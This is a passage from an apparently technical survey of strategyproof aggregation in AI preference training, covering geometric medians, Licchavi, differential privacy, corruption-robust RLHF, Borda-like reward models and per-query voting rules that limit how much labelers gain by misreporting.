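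A faction with one shared ideal has a bigger ellipse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues simulated 5,000 people who all wanted the same point alongside 500,000 others, and searched for the misreport that would help the faction most. The gain factor rose as the others' opinions became more stretched along one axis.

### A guarantee for large populations, and a possible spiral

For large populations, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a positive result. With high probability, no single person can gain by more than roughly the factor above, whatever she wants and whatever she reports. The proof makes several assumptions:

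- The other people's reports are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- This distribution has a smooth density and a finite average distance from the origin.
- There are at least five dimensions. Random points in many dimensions tend to lie far apart, so nobody else's report is likely to fall right next to the median, where the direction of that person's pull could change abruptly.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for a contested model, because campaigns coordinate their members and people copy each other's tactics. The strength of the guarantee also depends on Λ, which depends on what people report rather than what they believe.

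The incentive to lie could grow as more people lie. The best lie shifts a person's pull towards the polarised axis. If many people do this, the reports become flatter than the true opinions, Λ rises, and the next person has more to gain from the same lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect strategic people to end up ignoring every dimension of the vote except the most polarised one. If a community were choosing both a chatbot's political slant and how much detail it gives, reports would come to reflect only the argument about slant, and the result on detail would be a poor guide to how much detail people want.

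The spiral is a prediction from the geometry of the proof, and the paper doesn't simulate it round by round. It also requires people to work out a lie less obvious than exaggeration, and the students in Valencia didn't fully exploit even a simple line fit.

### Rescaling the dimensions

One possible repair is the *skewed geometric median*, which stretches or squeezes the space, finds the geometric median there, and then undoes the distortion. With the right distortion, a pull along the polarised axis counts for less and a pull across it counts for more, so contributors gain less by trading one for the other.

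The right choice depends on what people care about. In the example with Λ = 9, somebody who cares three times as much about the polarised axis as about the other could gain by a factor of up to 4.56 instead of 1.67. This is usual in politics, where people tend to care most about the questions that divide them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in a large population, rescaling to match one person's priorities removes her incentive to lie.

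But people with different priorities need different rescalings, and the learner can apply only one. Rescaling also moves the median and changes how strongly the others resist, so the learner can't determine the correct units directly from the original data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable rescaling always exists and how to compute it. If the learner estimates the rescaling from the reports, contributors gain another way to influence the outcome.

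The main alternative is to take the median of each coordinate separately. Kim and Roush proved in 1984 that, in two dimensions, only rules of this type are strategyproof and continuous and treat everyone alike. But these rules can give strange results. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero. The geometric median would give each project a third of the budget.

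### Licchavi: a shared model and personal ones

So far, each person has reported the model she wants directly. Most people can't write down the parameters of a model, but they can answer questions. Farhadkhani and colleagues designed a learner called Licchavi, named after a clan in ancient India known for an early form of democracy, that starts from such answers. It fits a personal model $\theta_n$ to each user's data $D_n$ and a shared model $\rho$ to the personal ones, by minimising

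$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}(\theta_n \mid D_n) \;+\; w \sum_n \sum_i \sqrt{\delta_n^2 + (\theta_{n,i} - \rho_i)^2}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{\delta_c}{\sqrt{1+|D_n|}} .$$

The first sum makes each personal model fit its user's answers. The second ties each personal model to the shared model, one parameter $i$ at a time. Earlier methods of this kind penalised the squared gap, so users pulled harder on the shared model the further their personal models were from it. A single user could therefore steer the shared model wherever they liked with surprisingly little data.

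In Licchavi, a user whose personal model differs from the shared model by a gap $z$ on some parameter pulls the shared model with a force of $wz/\sqrt{\delta_n^2+z^2}$, which never reaches $w$. With $w = 1$ and $\delta_c = 10$, a user with 99 answers pulls with a force of 0.71 if the gap is 1 and 0.995 if it is 10. A user with three answers pulls with a force of only 0.20 if the gap is 1, because three answers are weak evidence of what she wants.

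The cap applies to each parameter separately, so a user who pulls on one can still pull just as hard on the others. This removes the trade-off that Carla exploited. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that Licchavi is strategyproof, up to an error that shrinks to zero as a user answers more questions. The proof assumes that the loss on each user's data also splits into one part per parameter, and that enough honest answers reveal her preferred model. As with the strategyproof regression rules, the other users' data fix a range for each parameter, and a user who answers honestly gets the value in that range closest to the one she prefers.

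Most models don't split up like this. Even in a straight-line fit, raising the slope usually changes which intercept suits everyone else, so a user can ask for the wrong slope to get a better intercept. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, in general, Licchavi isn't α-strategyproof for any α. They also derive a limit on how much a user can gain by misreporting when there are many users. This limit is never worse than the geometric median's and is sometimes better. But the derivation replaces the other users' combined loss with a quadratic one, and they leave justifying this step to future work.

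The results also assume that users want the shared model's parameters to be close to their own. But contributors to a language model care about what it writes, and two sets of parameters can be far apart and still produce similar text.

In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues tested Licchavi by fine-tuning the last layer of a small language model on tweets that 100 users wrote during the 2016 US presidential election. They measured how often the correct next word was among the model's top three guesses. Licchavi improved this rate about as much as the squared penalty did, so the cap appeared to reduce accuracy very little. None of the users tried to steer the model, so the test provides no evidence about manipulation.

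A cap per user also does little to limit someone who can open a thousand accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts within two years, and argue that a safe learner should train only on data that provably come from a known user.

### Differential privacy as a limit on what lying can gain

The geometric median and Licchavi limit how hard each person pulls. *Differential privacy*, a standard from data protection, instead uses randomness to limit how much one person's report can change the result. A learner $M$ is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report from $t$ to $s$, while the others' reports stay the same, changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This ε measures privacy and is different from the ε in ε-strategyproofness.

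McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, first pointed out that such a learner leaves people with little reason to lie. Suppose a contributor values every possible result between 0 and 1. If a lie makes each result at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely, it makes her average value $U$ at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as large, so

$$U(\text{lie}) - U(\text{honest}) \;\le\; (e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\,U(\text{honest}) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} - 1 .$$

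For ε = 0.1, a contributor can gain at most 0.105 by lying. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) emphasises that this bound holds for any preferences and doesn't require payments, whereas the median needs preferences to be single-peaked. The bound also covers coalitions, but it is looser for them. For $k$ people, ε becomes $k\varepsilon$, so five people acting together could gain up to 0.65 each.

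McSherry and Talwar's *exponential mechanism* achieves this by choosing each option with a probability proportional to $e^{n\varepsilon F/2}$, where $n$ is the number of people and $F$ is the average value they report for the option. Suppose 1,000 people report average values of 0.6 for version A of a model and 0.5 for version B. With ε = 0.1, the learner picks A 99.3% of the time. With only 100 people, it picks A 62% of the time, so the same level of privacy makes the learner choose the worse version more often in small groups.

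Suppose one of the 1,000 people values A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. If she reports 0 and 1 instead, B's chance rises from 0.67% to 0.70%. She gains about 0.00003, far below the limit of 0.105.

The proof works equally well with the lie and the honest report swapped, so telling the truth can't gain her more than 0.105 over any lie either. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, point out that every report is then approximately the best one, and that lying can even be strictly better than honesty. Lying is strictly better in this example, since exaggerating always makes B a little more likely. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) adds that people may lie just to keep their real views hidden. A paid labeler could misreport just to save a few seconds of thought.

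Lies can also add up. If 400 of the 1,000 people share her view and all exaggerate as she did, A's reported average falls to 0.4 and B's rises to 0.66. The learner then picks B almost every time, although each of the 400 has almost no influence alone.

Nissim and colleagues fix the weak incentive by adding a small risk for liars. With a small probability $q$, their learner ignores the reports, chooses at random, and holds each person to the choice her report implies. In their example, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes, and each person then joins her favourite of the two. Someone might rank her second choice last to improve the chances of her first.

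Suppose she values the three programmes at 1, 0.5 and 0, and $q$ is 6%. A random pair leaves out her first choice a third of the time, and her lie then puts her in the programme she likes least instead of her second choice. Her average loss from lying is therefore 0.06 × ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.01. Nissim and colleagues show that she can gain at most 2ε by lying, so honesty is strictly best if ε is below 0.005. At ε = 0.005, the exponential mechanism needs 20,000 people to be as decisive as it was with 1,000 people at ε = 0.1.

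This works because each person ends up in a programme of her own. People who share one model have no separate choices that the learner could hold them to. The learner could instead let a randomly drawn contributor decide, but then a lie hurts the person who told it only if she is drawn, about one time in $n$. To keep the gain from lying below that expected loss, ε would have to be so small that the exponential mechanism would be at most 1.28 times as likely to pick the best option as the worst.

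### Preference training that tolerates corrupted comparisons

Several recent methods come with guarantees that RLHF will still work if some of the comparisons are false. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker can inspect the dataset and change a fixed share of it in any way. Their learner fits a reward model, sets aside the share of comparisons that fit worst, refits, and repeats. It then picks a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward model consistent with the data.

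The loss grows roughly in proportion to the corrupted share if the comparisons cover every relevant direction well, and with the square root or fourth root of that share if coverage is weaker. These results assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and Mandal and colleagues tested the method only in a simulated grid world.

*Square χPO* (2025) gave the first guarantee against false labels for alignment methods with much more general models. Its bound grew with the square root of α, the share of labels that are corrupted. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) showed that the same algorithm's loss grows only in proportion to α. If 1% of the labels are false, the α term is 0.01 instead of 0.1, before constants.

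Weng and colleagues also show how much privacy reduces accuracy in this setting. The standard method flips each label at random with probability $1/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, which is 47.5% for ε = 0.1. This increases the sampling error about 20-fold, so the developer needs about 400 times as many comparisons to compensate. Even then, the limit on what a contributor can gain by lying applies to one label, and someone who supplies hundreds has far more influence. If the flipping happens on her own device and she bypasses it, her false labels also count about 20 times as much in the bound.

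None of this makes honesty the best choice. These guarantees assume all clean labels come from one true reward function, with random variation. When labelers really disagree, no such function exists, and a learner that sets aside the worst-fitting comparisons may drop an honest minority's labels. A labeler who expects this has a reason to disguise her views.

The guarantees also limit the wrong quantity. In the earlier example with five labelers, the fifth raised answer A from 40% to 92% by always choosing it. This lowered the labelers' average score by only about 0.02, because the group as a whole was almost indifferent between the answers. A guarantee that allows for a fifth of the labels being false could easily permit so small a loss. But the fifth labeler gained 0.32, so she still had a good reason to lie. If the other four respond by exaggerating too, every label comes from someone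 who is misreporting, and guarantees that require a corrupted share below one half no longer apply.

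## Can training on human preferences be made strategyproof?

Ordinary preference training doesn't make honesty a labeler's best choice either, because it works much like an old voting rule that rewards misreporting.

### Pooled comparisons act like a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that a reward model fitted to many people's pooled comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is each answer's average win rate against the others.

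*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their actual win rates. With these scores, the Bradley–Terry formula must predict each answer's average win rate correctly. If it predicted 60% for an answer that actually wins 70% of the time, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. All answers face the same opponents, so an answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher actual one.

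Suppose five labelers compare four answers, A, B, C and D, and always pick the one they prefer. Three prefer A to B, two prefer B to A, and all five think C and D are much worse. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C and D, for an average of 87%. B averages 80%, so A gets the highest score. Now suppose one of B's two supporters falsely claims to prefer C and D to A, but reports her other preferences truthfully. A's win rate against C and against D falls to 80%, its average falls to 73%, and B gets the highest score.

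The result is exact only if labelers compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score. A real reward model is trained on few of the possible pairs and has to generalise, so it approximates a Borda count. Some developers also keep only the majority verdict on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. The lie about C and D then fails, because A still beats each of them by four votes to one. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that other lies will sometimes work.

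Labelers who care a lot have a particular reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The other users need this information badly, but each of their comparisons counts no more than anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, their comparisons don't show how strongly they prefer it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such comparisons to identify the answer with the highest average benefit.

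### Two labelers and two answers

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that people's choices vary in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. Under this assumption, somebody who picks an answer 56% of the time cares less than somebody who picks it 90% of the time. Each label is also linked to the person who supplied it, so the learner can estimate how strongly each person feels. But this lets labelers misreport how strongly they feel.

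In the model, each of $k$ labelers judges $n$ pairs of answers chosen by the developer. A known function maps each answer to $d$ feature values, such as how detailed or how cautious it is. Each labeler has a private weight for each feature, and her reward from an answer is the weighted sum of its features. She can misreport by choosing as though she had different weights, but she can't change individual labels afterward. The goal is to learn the policy with the highest average reward.

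Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two labelers, whose true weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Answer | Features | Labeler 1's reward | Labeler 2's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

If both are honest, the learner picks a. Suppose labeler 1 chooses as though her weights were (1, −1), pretending to dislike the feature that labeler 2 wants. Her apparent reward from a drops to 0, so the apparent average for a is 1/4. The average for b is still 3/8, so the learner picks b. Labeler 1's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true average falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

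The lie would be hard to spot because it raises the rate at which labeler 1 picks b over a only from 56%, the honest rate, to 68%. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that labelers could not manipulate the model this way if they could report only which answer they prefer and not how strongly.

Labeler 2 can respond by doubling her weights to (0, 2), which brings back a. As with the mean, only a limit on reports stops the two labelers from escalating.

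Some training methods try to protect whoever is worst off instead of maximising the average, but the same lie works on them too. If labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2), she gets 1/2 from a and 3/8 from b. When both labelers report honestly, the learner picks a, which gives each of them 1/2. If labeler 1 instead reports (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from a, so the learner switches to b.

### How one labeler can ruin the result

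The damage can be far greater than in this example. Kleine Buening and colleagues study a method that estimates each labeler's weights and maximises cautious estimates of average reward. They prove that, under this method, a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all of the welfare that honest reports would have produced.

Their construction has five labelers and weights whose length is at most 4. Four of the labelers have weights of (1, 0, 0), and the fifth has weights of (0, 1, 0). Answer a has features of about (10, 0, 0), so it gives each of the four a reward of 10 and the fifth nothing. Answer b has features of about (0, 0.1, 10), so it gives the fifth labeler 0.1 and the others nothing. None of the labelers value the third feature, which might be the number of emojis.

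The fifth labeler pretends to care only about emojis, with weights of (0, 0, 4). Her apparent reward from b is then about 40, which is also the total the other four get from a. With the exact feature values in the proof, b scores slightly higher, so the learner picks it. The true total reward falls from 40 to 0.1, and she gains only that 0.1.

This works because the four honest labelers use only a quarter of the influence the limit allows. If the learner rescaled everybody's weights to the same length, a would win by about 40 to 10, but the method still wouldn't be strategyproof. In the example with two labelers, the weights (1, −1) would become (0.71, −0.71), and the apparent total for b would be 0.53, still more than the 0.50 for a.

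### Why strategyproof methods can lose so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, where $k$ is the number of labelers. On a scale where each labeler's favourite answer is worth 1, the worst-case shortfall in average reward is at least $(k-1)/k$. More data don't help, because the loss remains even with perfect knowledge of everybody's reports.

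The proof turns elections into preference-training problems:

1. Take any election and replace each candidate with an answer that has a feature of its own. Labelers can then value each answer independently of the others.
2. Give each labeler a reward of 1 from her favourite, slightly less than 1 from her second choice, and almost nothing from the rest.
3. A strategyproof learner for such problems would also be a strategyproof voting rule. If it doesn't use chance, it must follow one fixed labeler or only ever pick between the same two answers.
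4. Suppose it follows one labeler. Her favourite may be worth almost nothing to everybody else, while her second choice is everybody else's favourite. With five labelers, her favourite gives a total reward of about 1, and her second choice would have given almost 5.
5. Suppose it only picks between two answers. All the labelers may agree that both are nearly worthless.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use another example to cover rules that choose by lottery. Each labeler has a private favourite that is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, and everybody values one compromise at, say, 0.99. A random dictatorship picks the favourite of a randomly chosen labeler, for a total value of about 1. With five labelers, the compromise would give a total of 4.95.

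This part of the published proof has a gap because it does not cover lotteries that let a labeler choose from a limited menu. Suppose the learner draws one labeler at random and lets her choose from a random half of the answers. She has no reason to lie. A quarter of the time, her menu includes the compromise but not her private favourite, so she picks the compromise. The expected total is about 1.7, which is 35% of the best possible total and above the claimed limit of 20%.

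In a harder example, each labeler has 99 private favourites, all slightly better than the compromise. In the least favourable case, a labeler choosing from a random menu picks the compromise at most 1% of the time. As the number of private favourites grows, the ratio falls back towards $1/k$.

If no answer has a negative value, following one fixed labeler guarantees a total of at least 1 out of a possible $k$, which matches the limit on this scale. In the worst case, then, no strategyproof method does better than ignoring all the labelers except one.

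### What the impossibility depends on

The proof assumes that labelers might rank the answers in any order, which requires as many features as there are answers. If the answers differ on only one feature and each labeler wants either as much or as little of it as possible, a majority vote is strategyproof.

The loss in the theorem also requires severe disagreement among labelers. If they all had the same reward function, following one of them would lose nothing. The theorem establishes what could happen with some group of labelers, but it doesn't predict the loss for a typical group.

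Requiring exact strategyproofness matters even more. Suppose 1,000 labelers each have one private favourite and all value the compromise at 0.99. A random dictatorship achieves about 0.1% of the best possible total welfare. The exponential mechanism with a privacy parameter of 0.1 picks the compromise almost every time, and one labeler can gain at most 0.105 by lying. So with many labelers, tolerating a small gain from lying can recover nearly all of the lost welfare, provided that few people exploit it.

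Finally, the theorem assumes that the learner can't use payments.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that relaxes two of these conditions. It restricts which combinations of features are possible, and it tolerates a small gain from lying. They call it the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's choices as probable as possible. It works as follows:

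1. The learner computes this estimate separately for each labeler.
2. Around each estimate, it draws a *confidence set* $C_i$, a region that very probably contains the weights the labeler is reporting. The region is narrow for features that her comparisons tested often and wide for the others.
3. It takes one set of weights from each labeler's region and finds the median weight for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of possible medians, $\mathscr{C}$.
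4. For each policy, it calculates the reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. It chooses the policy for which this worst case is best.

If $z_\pi$ lists the average features of the answers that policy $\pi$ gives, the chosen policy is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta \in \mathscr{C}} \; \theta \cdot z_\pi, \qquad \mathscr{C} = \{\mathrm{med}(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k) : \theta_i \in C_i\}.$$

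With unlimited data, each region shrinks to a point and the method becomes much simpler. Suppose that each feature can take any average value from −1 to 1, independently of the others. The best policy then sets a feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative, which amounts to a majority vote of the labelers on that feature.

For example, five labelers might assign weights of 3, 1, 0.5, −1 and −4 to the level of detail. The median, 0.5, is positive, so the model gives as much detail as it can. Each labeler does best by reporting honestly, for the same reason as when the model was a single number.

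### Why the features have to be independent

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average features of all possible policies fill a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions. The learner can then change one feature without affecting the others, so it can hold a separate vote on each.

Without the box, labelers can gain by misreporting how much they value one feature to get more of another. Suppose the two answers from before, a with features (1/2, 1/2) and b with features (3/4, 0), are judged by three labelers with weights of (10, 4), (6, 10) and (6, 0). The medians are 6 and 4, so a scores 5, b scores 4.5, and the learner picks a. The first labeler gets 7 from a and would get 7.5 from b. If she reports (10, 0), the second median drops to 0, the score of a drops to 3, and the learner picks b. She gains by hiding that she likes the second feature because b has more of the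 first. The labelers' average reward falls from 6 to 5.5.

If the available answers filled the whole box, they would include one with features (3/4, 1/2). All three labelers would like it at least as much as a or b, and they would have nothing to trade.

The assumption therefore rules out the trade-offs that cause much of the disagreement. A chatbot's answer can't be both as thorough and as short as possible, nor can it both refuse a dangerous request and answer it in full. The elections in the impossibility proof also violate the assumption, since picking one answer more often means picking the others less often. The theorem doesn't apply to the method because of this assumption, which is also the main reason to doubt that the guarantee would apply to a real language model.

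### How much a labeler can still gain

With limited data, honesty is only approximately optimal. Suppose one labeler's weight on a feature is 0.1, two others have weights of 5, and two have weights of −5, so her weight is the median. The learner correctly estimates the median at 0.1, but with a margin of error of 0.3, so its range runs from −0.2 to 0.4. Because that range includes negative values, the learner cautiously sets the feature to 0, which gives her no reward. If she chooses as though her weight were 1, the range becomes 0.7 to 1.3 and the learner sets the feature to 1, which raises her true reward by 0.1.

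In general, a labeler can gain only about as much as the learner's uncertainty about her. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain is at most

$$\text{constant} \times \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

which is of order $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$. More features mean more weights to estimate from the same comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler halves the limit. The constant grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because somebody who almost always picks the same answer reveals little about how strongly she prefers it.

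The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly labeler $i$'s comparisons cover the features that policies could produce. Suppose there are two features and each comparison varies only one of them, by one unit. If half the comparisons vary each feature, $\kappa_i$ is 2. If only 1% vary the second feature, $\kappa_i$ is about 10, and the developer needs about 25 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Labelers can't change $\kappa_i$, because it depends on which pairs they see, not on how they answer.

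Most guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset need good coverage only of the best policy, because a pessimistic learner can avoid other policies that the data cover poorly. Strategyproofness needs broader coverage because honesty has to be each labeler's best choice whatever the others report. Their reports could push the learner towards any corner of the box, so each labeler's data must show what she wants there too.

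Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a weaker guarantee needs less data. If honesty only has to be the best choice when everyone else is honest, the comparisons need to cover only the policy that honest reports would produce.

A labeler who gains by lying does so by exaggerating her weights without changing their signs. The limit on lost welfare stays the same even if every labeler does this. But the dataset will then overstate how strongly people feel, so a developer shouldn't reuse it for a method that relies on the strength of preferences.

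### How much welfare the method loses

Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kleine Buening and colleagues put the loss in average reward at no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa^* \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the labelers' data cover the best policy.

The term $\sqrt{d/k}$ comes from using the median weights when welfare depends on the average weights. The proof treats the labelers as random draws from a population and relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average as the number of labelers grows. The lemma is true if the weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but false in general.

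In the Pell Grant example, suppose 80% of users give information about the grants a weight of −1 and 20% give it a weight of 10. The average weight is 1.2, so the best policy includes as much of this information as possible. The median is −1, so the method leaves out as much as possible, and the average reward is −1.2 instead of 1.2. Adding labelers does not change this result. The claim that the method converges to the best policy therefore fails when a minority feels strongly enough to outweigh a majority with weak preferences. Borda counts have the same weakness.

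The other term, $k\kappa^*\sqrt{d/n}$, comes from estimation errors. It has a factor of $k$ because the proof replaces the labelers' estimated weights with their true weights one person at a time and adds up the largest shift each replacement could cause. If the number of labelers doubled, the developer would need four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the term constant.

The factor of $k$ is probably avoidable. If every labeler's estimated weight on a feature is off by at most 0.1, the median is also off by at most 0.1, however many labelers there are. A proof based on this fact would replace $k$ with a factor that depends on the number of features and how well the data cover each one.

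Even so, guarding against misreporting by every labeler reduces accuracy when the labelers agree. If they all have the same reward function, the $\sqrt{d/k}$ term disappears, but the bound still contains the factor of $k$. Pooling all $kn$ comparisons would give an error of order $\sqrt{d/(kn)}$, which is smaller than the bound by a factor of $k^{1.5}$, or 1,000 for 100 labelers. A better proof may close some of this gap, but separate estimates from $n$ comparisons each will always be noisier than one estimate from all of them.

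### Tests, extensions and a weaker goal

The preprint by Kleine Buening and colleagues contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on a language model. They extend the results to tasks with several steps, where labelers compare whole sequences of actions, as long as the average features still fill a box. They leave to future work rewards that aren't weighted sums of known features, restricted sets of policies, and other models of how people choose. An and Du also list incentive guarantees as an open problem in learned methods for collective decisions.

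Using the median also prevents misreporting only if labelers care about the resulting model. Hao and Duan, in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), study labelers who instead want the system to adopt their own report. If the system adopts the median, a labeler with an unusual opinion has no chance of being adopted when she reports honestly, so she does better to report what she expects the median to be. In equilibrium, everybody reports the same number, which needn't match anyone's opinion. Hao and Duan replace the median with a weighted average and gradually shift the weight towards the most accurate labelers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies the same problem for workers who give feedback repeatedly and may therefore misreport now to gain influence later.

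Another option is to accept that individuals can gain by lying but limit what a whole group can achieve. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) group people by their favourite answer. They require that a group making up a share $w$ of the population can't use misreporting to get its favourite chosen with probability above $\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1 > 0$ and $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$. In the strictest version, $\gamma_1 = 1$, so a group of 10% can get its favourite chosen at most 10% of the time.

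Standard preference training without a penalty on drift violates every version of this condition, because the trained model always gives the highest-scoring answer. A group that lifts its favourite from second place to first therefore raises that answer's probability from 0 to 100%. A random dictatorship, which picks one contributor at random and gives their favourite answer, satisfies the strictest version.

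However, a developer can't run a random dictatorship on pooled comparisons, because they don't reveal how many labelers favour each answer. Suppose half of the labelers rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each answer wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The pooled data would be identical if half ranked the answers B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the labelers in the second. Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore work out which populations could have produced the comparisons and choose a policy that satisfies a weaker version of the condition for all of them. They tested this on recommendation tasks and language models. A developer who records who gave each label could instead find out each person's favourite and choose one person's at random.

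## Does voting on each query separately make preference training strategyproof?

The median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues holds a separate vote on each feature, so it requires answers whose features can vary independently. Wojtowicz and colleagues remove this requirement by holding a vote on each *query*, meaning a prompt with two candidate answers. A labeler may have to trade detail for caution when she picks an answer, but she still prefers one of the two, and the vote uses only that preference.

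### A model's impact

As before, known features describe each answer, and a person's reward is a weighted sum of those features. For query $z$, $\alpha_z$ is the first answer's features minus the second's, and $\theta_n$ is person $n$'s weights. Then $\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n$ is her score gap, or how much more she likes the first answer. A model with weights $\theta$ gives the first answer with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

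Wojtowicz and colleagues measure her welfare by how much better she does than if the model tossed a coin on every query:

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[(\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n)\big(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac12\big)\Big] = \theta_n \cdot \psi(\theta), \qquad \psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

The average is over the queries the model will receive in use. The vector $\psi(\theta)$ is the model's *impact*, which lists how much more of each feature people get than they would from coin tosses. Her weights are the same on every query, so they factor out of the average, which makes her welfare linear in the impact. Her welfare isn't linear in the model's own weights, because doubling those can't push a probability above 1.

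Answer a from earlier has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0), a difference of (−1/4, 1/2). A model that always gives a has an impact of (−1/8, 1/4), one that always gives b has the opposite impact, and models that mix the two answers fill the line segment between those points. Each further query adds another segment, and together the segments form a many-sided shape. The shape is convex because any weighted average of two models' probabilities gives another possible model. It is symmetric because reversing every decision reverses the impact, but it needn't be a box, so features can conflict.

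Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that each impact strictly inside the shape corresponds to exactly one model, if we ignore differences in weights that never affect a query. A developer can therefore choose the impact and then work out the model.

### Choosing from a menu

A rule that turns reports into an impact is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person the item her report ranks highest from a menu that her own report cannot change. The menu may depend on what the others report. The argument follows *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* (Barberà and Peleg, 1990).

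With the median of five numbers, if the others report 2, 3, 4 and 5, the fifth person can get any result from 3 to 4. If she wants 11, an honest report gets her 4, the closest result available to her. Under the mean, an honest report of 11 gets her 5, although she could get 11 by reporting a higher number.

If a contributor's menu doesn't depend on her report, a lie can only get her another item from the same menu, and an honest report already gets her the best one. Conversely, under any strategyproof rule, we can define her menu as every outcome she could bring about by some report. Honesty must then get her the best item on that menu, or she would gain by lying.

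This makes it easier to check whether a given rule is strategyproof, but it doesn't identify all the rules that are. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that identifying them all is a long-standing open problem when rules may use lotteries, even for a finite set of options. They study one family of rules instead.

### One vote per query

In this family of rules, called *voting by issues*, each person's report counts only as a vote for the answer she prefers on each query. The rule turns the votes on query $z$ into a number $f_z$, from 1 (always give the first answer) to −1 (always give the second). An extra vote for an answer must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must make it certain. Majority voting qualifies, and so do rules that give some people more weight than others.

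Person $n$'s welfare is then

$$U_n = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f_z \,(\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n)\big].$$

If she prefers the first answer to a query, she wants $f_z$ as high as possible, and she can raise it only by voting for that answer. Likewise, if she prefers the second answer, she wants $f_z$ as low as possible and can lower it only by voting for the second. An honest report casts her best vote on every query, so no other report can do better. She can't gain by exaggerating either, because the rule ignores the size of her score gaps. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't require the rule to follow one fixed person, since each query has only two answers and her gains add up across queries.

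The family resembles a classical family of voting rules from *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, in which Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti extended the median to several dimensions. They showed that, when preferences are single-peaked, every strategyproof rule that can reach all outcomes has this form.

In the previous section's example, one of the three labelers could get answer b under a median of weights only by hiding that she liked the second feature. In a majority vote, b wins two to one when she reports honestly, so she has no reason to lie. But the average reward is still 5.5 instead of 6, as it was after her lie, so voting does not recover the lost welfare.

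### A fixed model that imitates a lottery

A random dictatorship also belongs to this family. Drawing one labeler and deploying her favourite model has the same average effect as drawing a new labeler for every query and giving the answer she prefers. In both cases, an answer's probability is the chance of drawing a labeler who voted for it. The developer must fix each labeler's chance of being drawn before seeing any reports.

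The developer doesn't have to run the lottery. The lottery's average impact lies inside the shape or on its edge, so a single fixed model can match that average exactly or come as close as the developer likes.

Suppose half of a model's queries are about health and half are about travel. The longer answer has one extra unit of detail on health queries and two on travel queries. Three of five labelers want more detail and two want less. The lottery gives the longer answer 60% of the time on both. A fixed model with a single weight, 0.244 on detail, gives it 56% of the time on health queries and 62% on travel queries. The model and the lottery both give an average of 0.15 units more detail per query than coin tosses would, so they are equally good for every labeler.

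### When ordinary RLHF is already strategyproof

Ordinary RLHF, which pools everybody's labels, can produce this very model. Fitting a reward model to the pooled labels means adjusting its weights until

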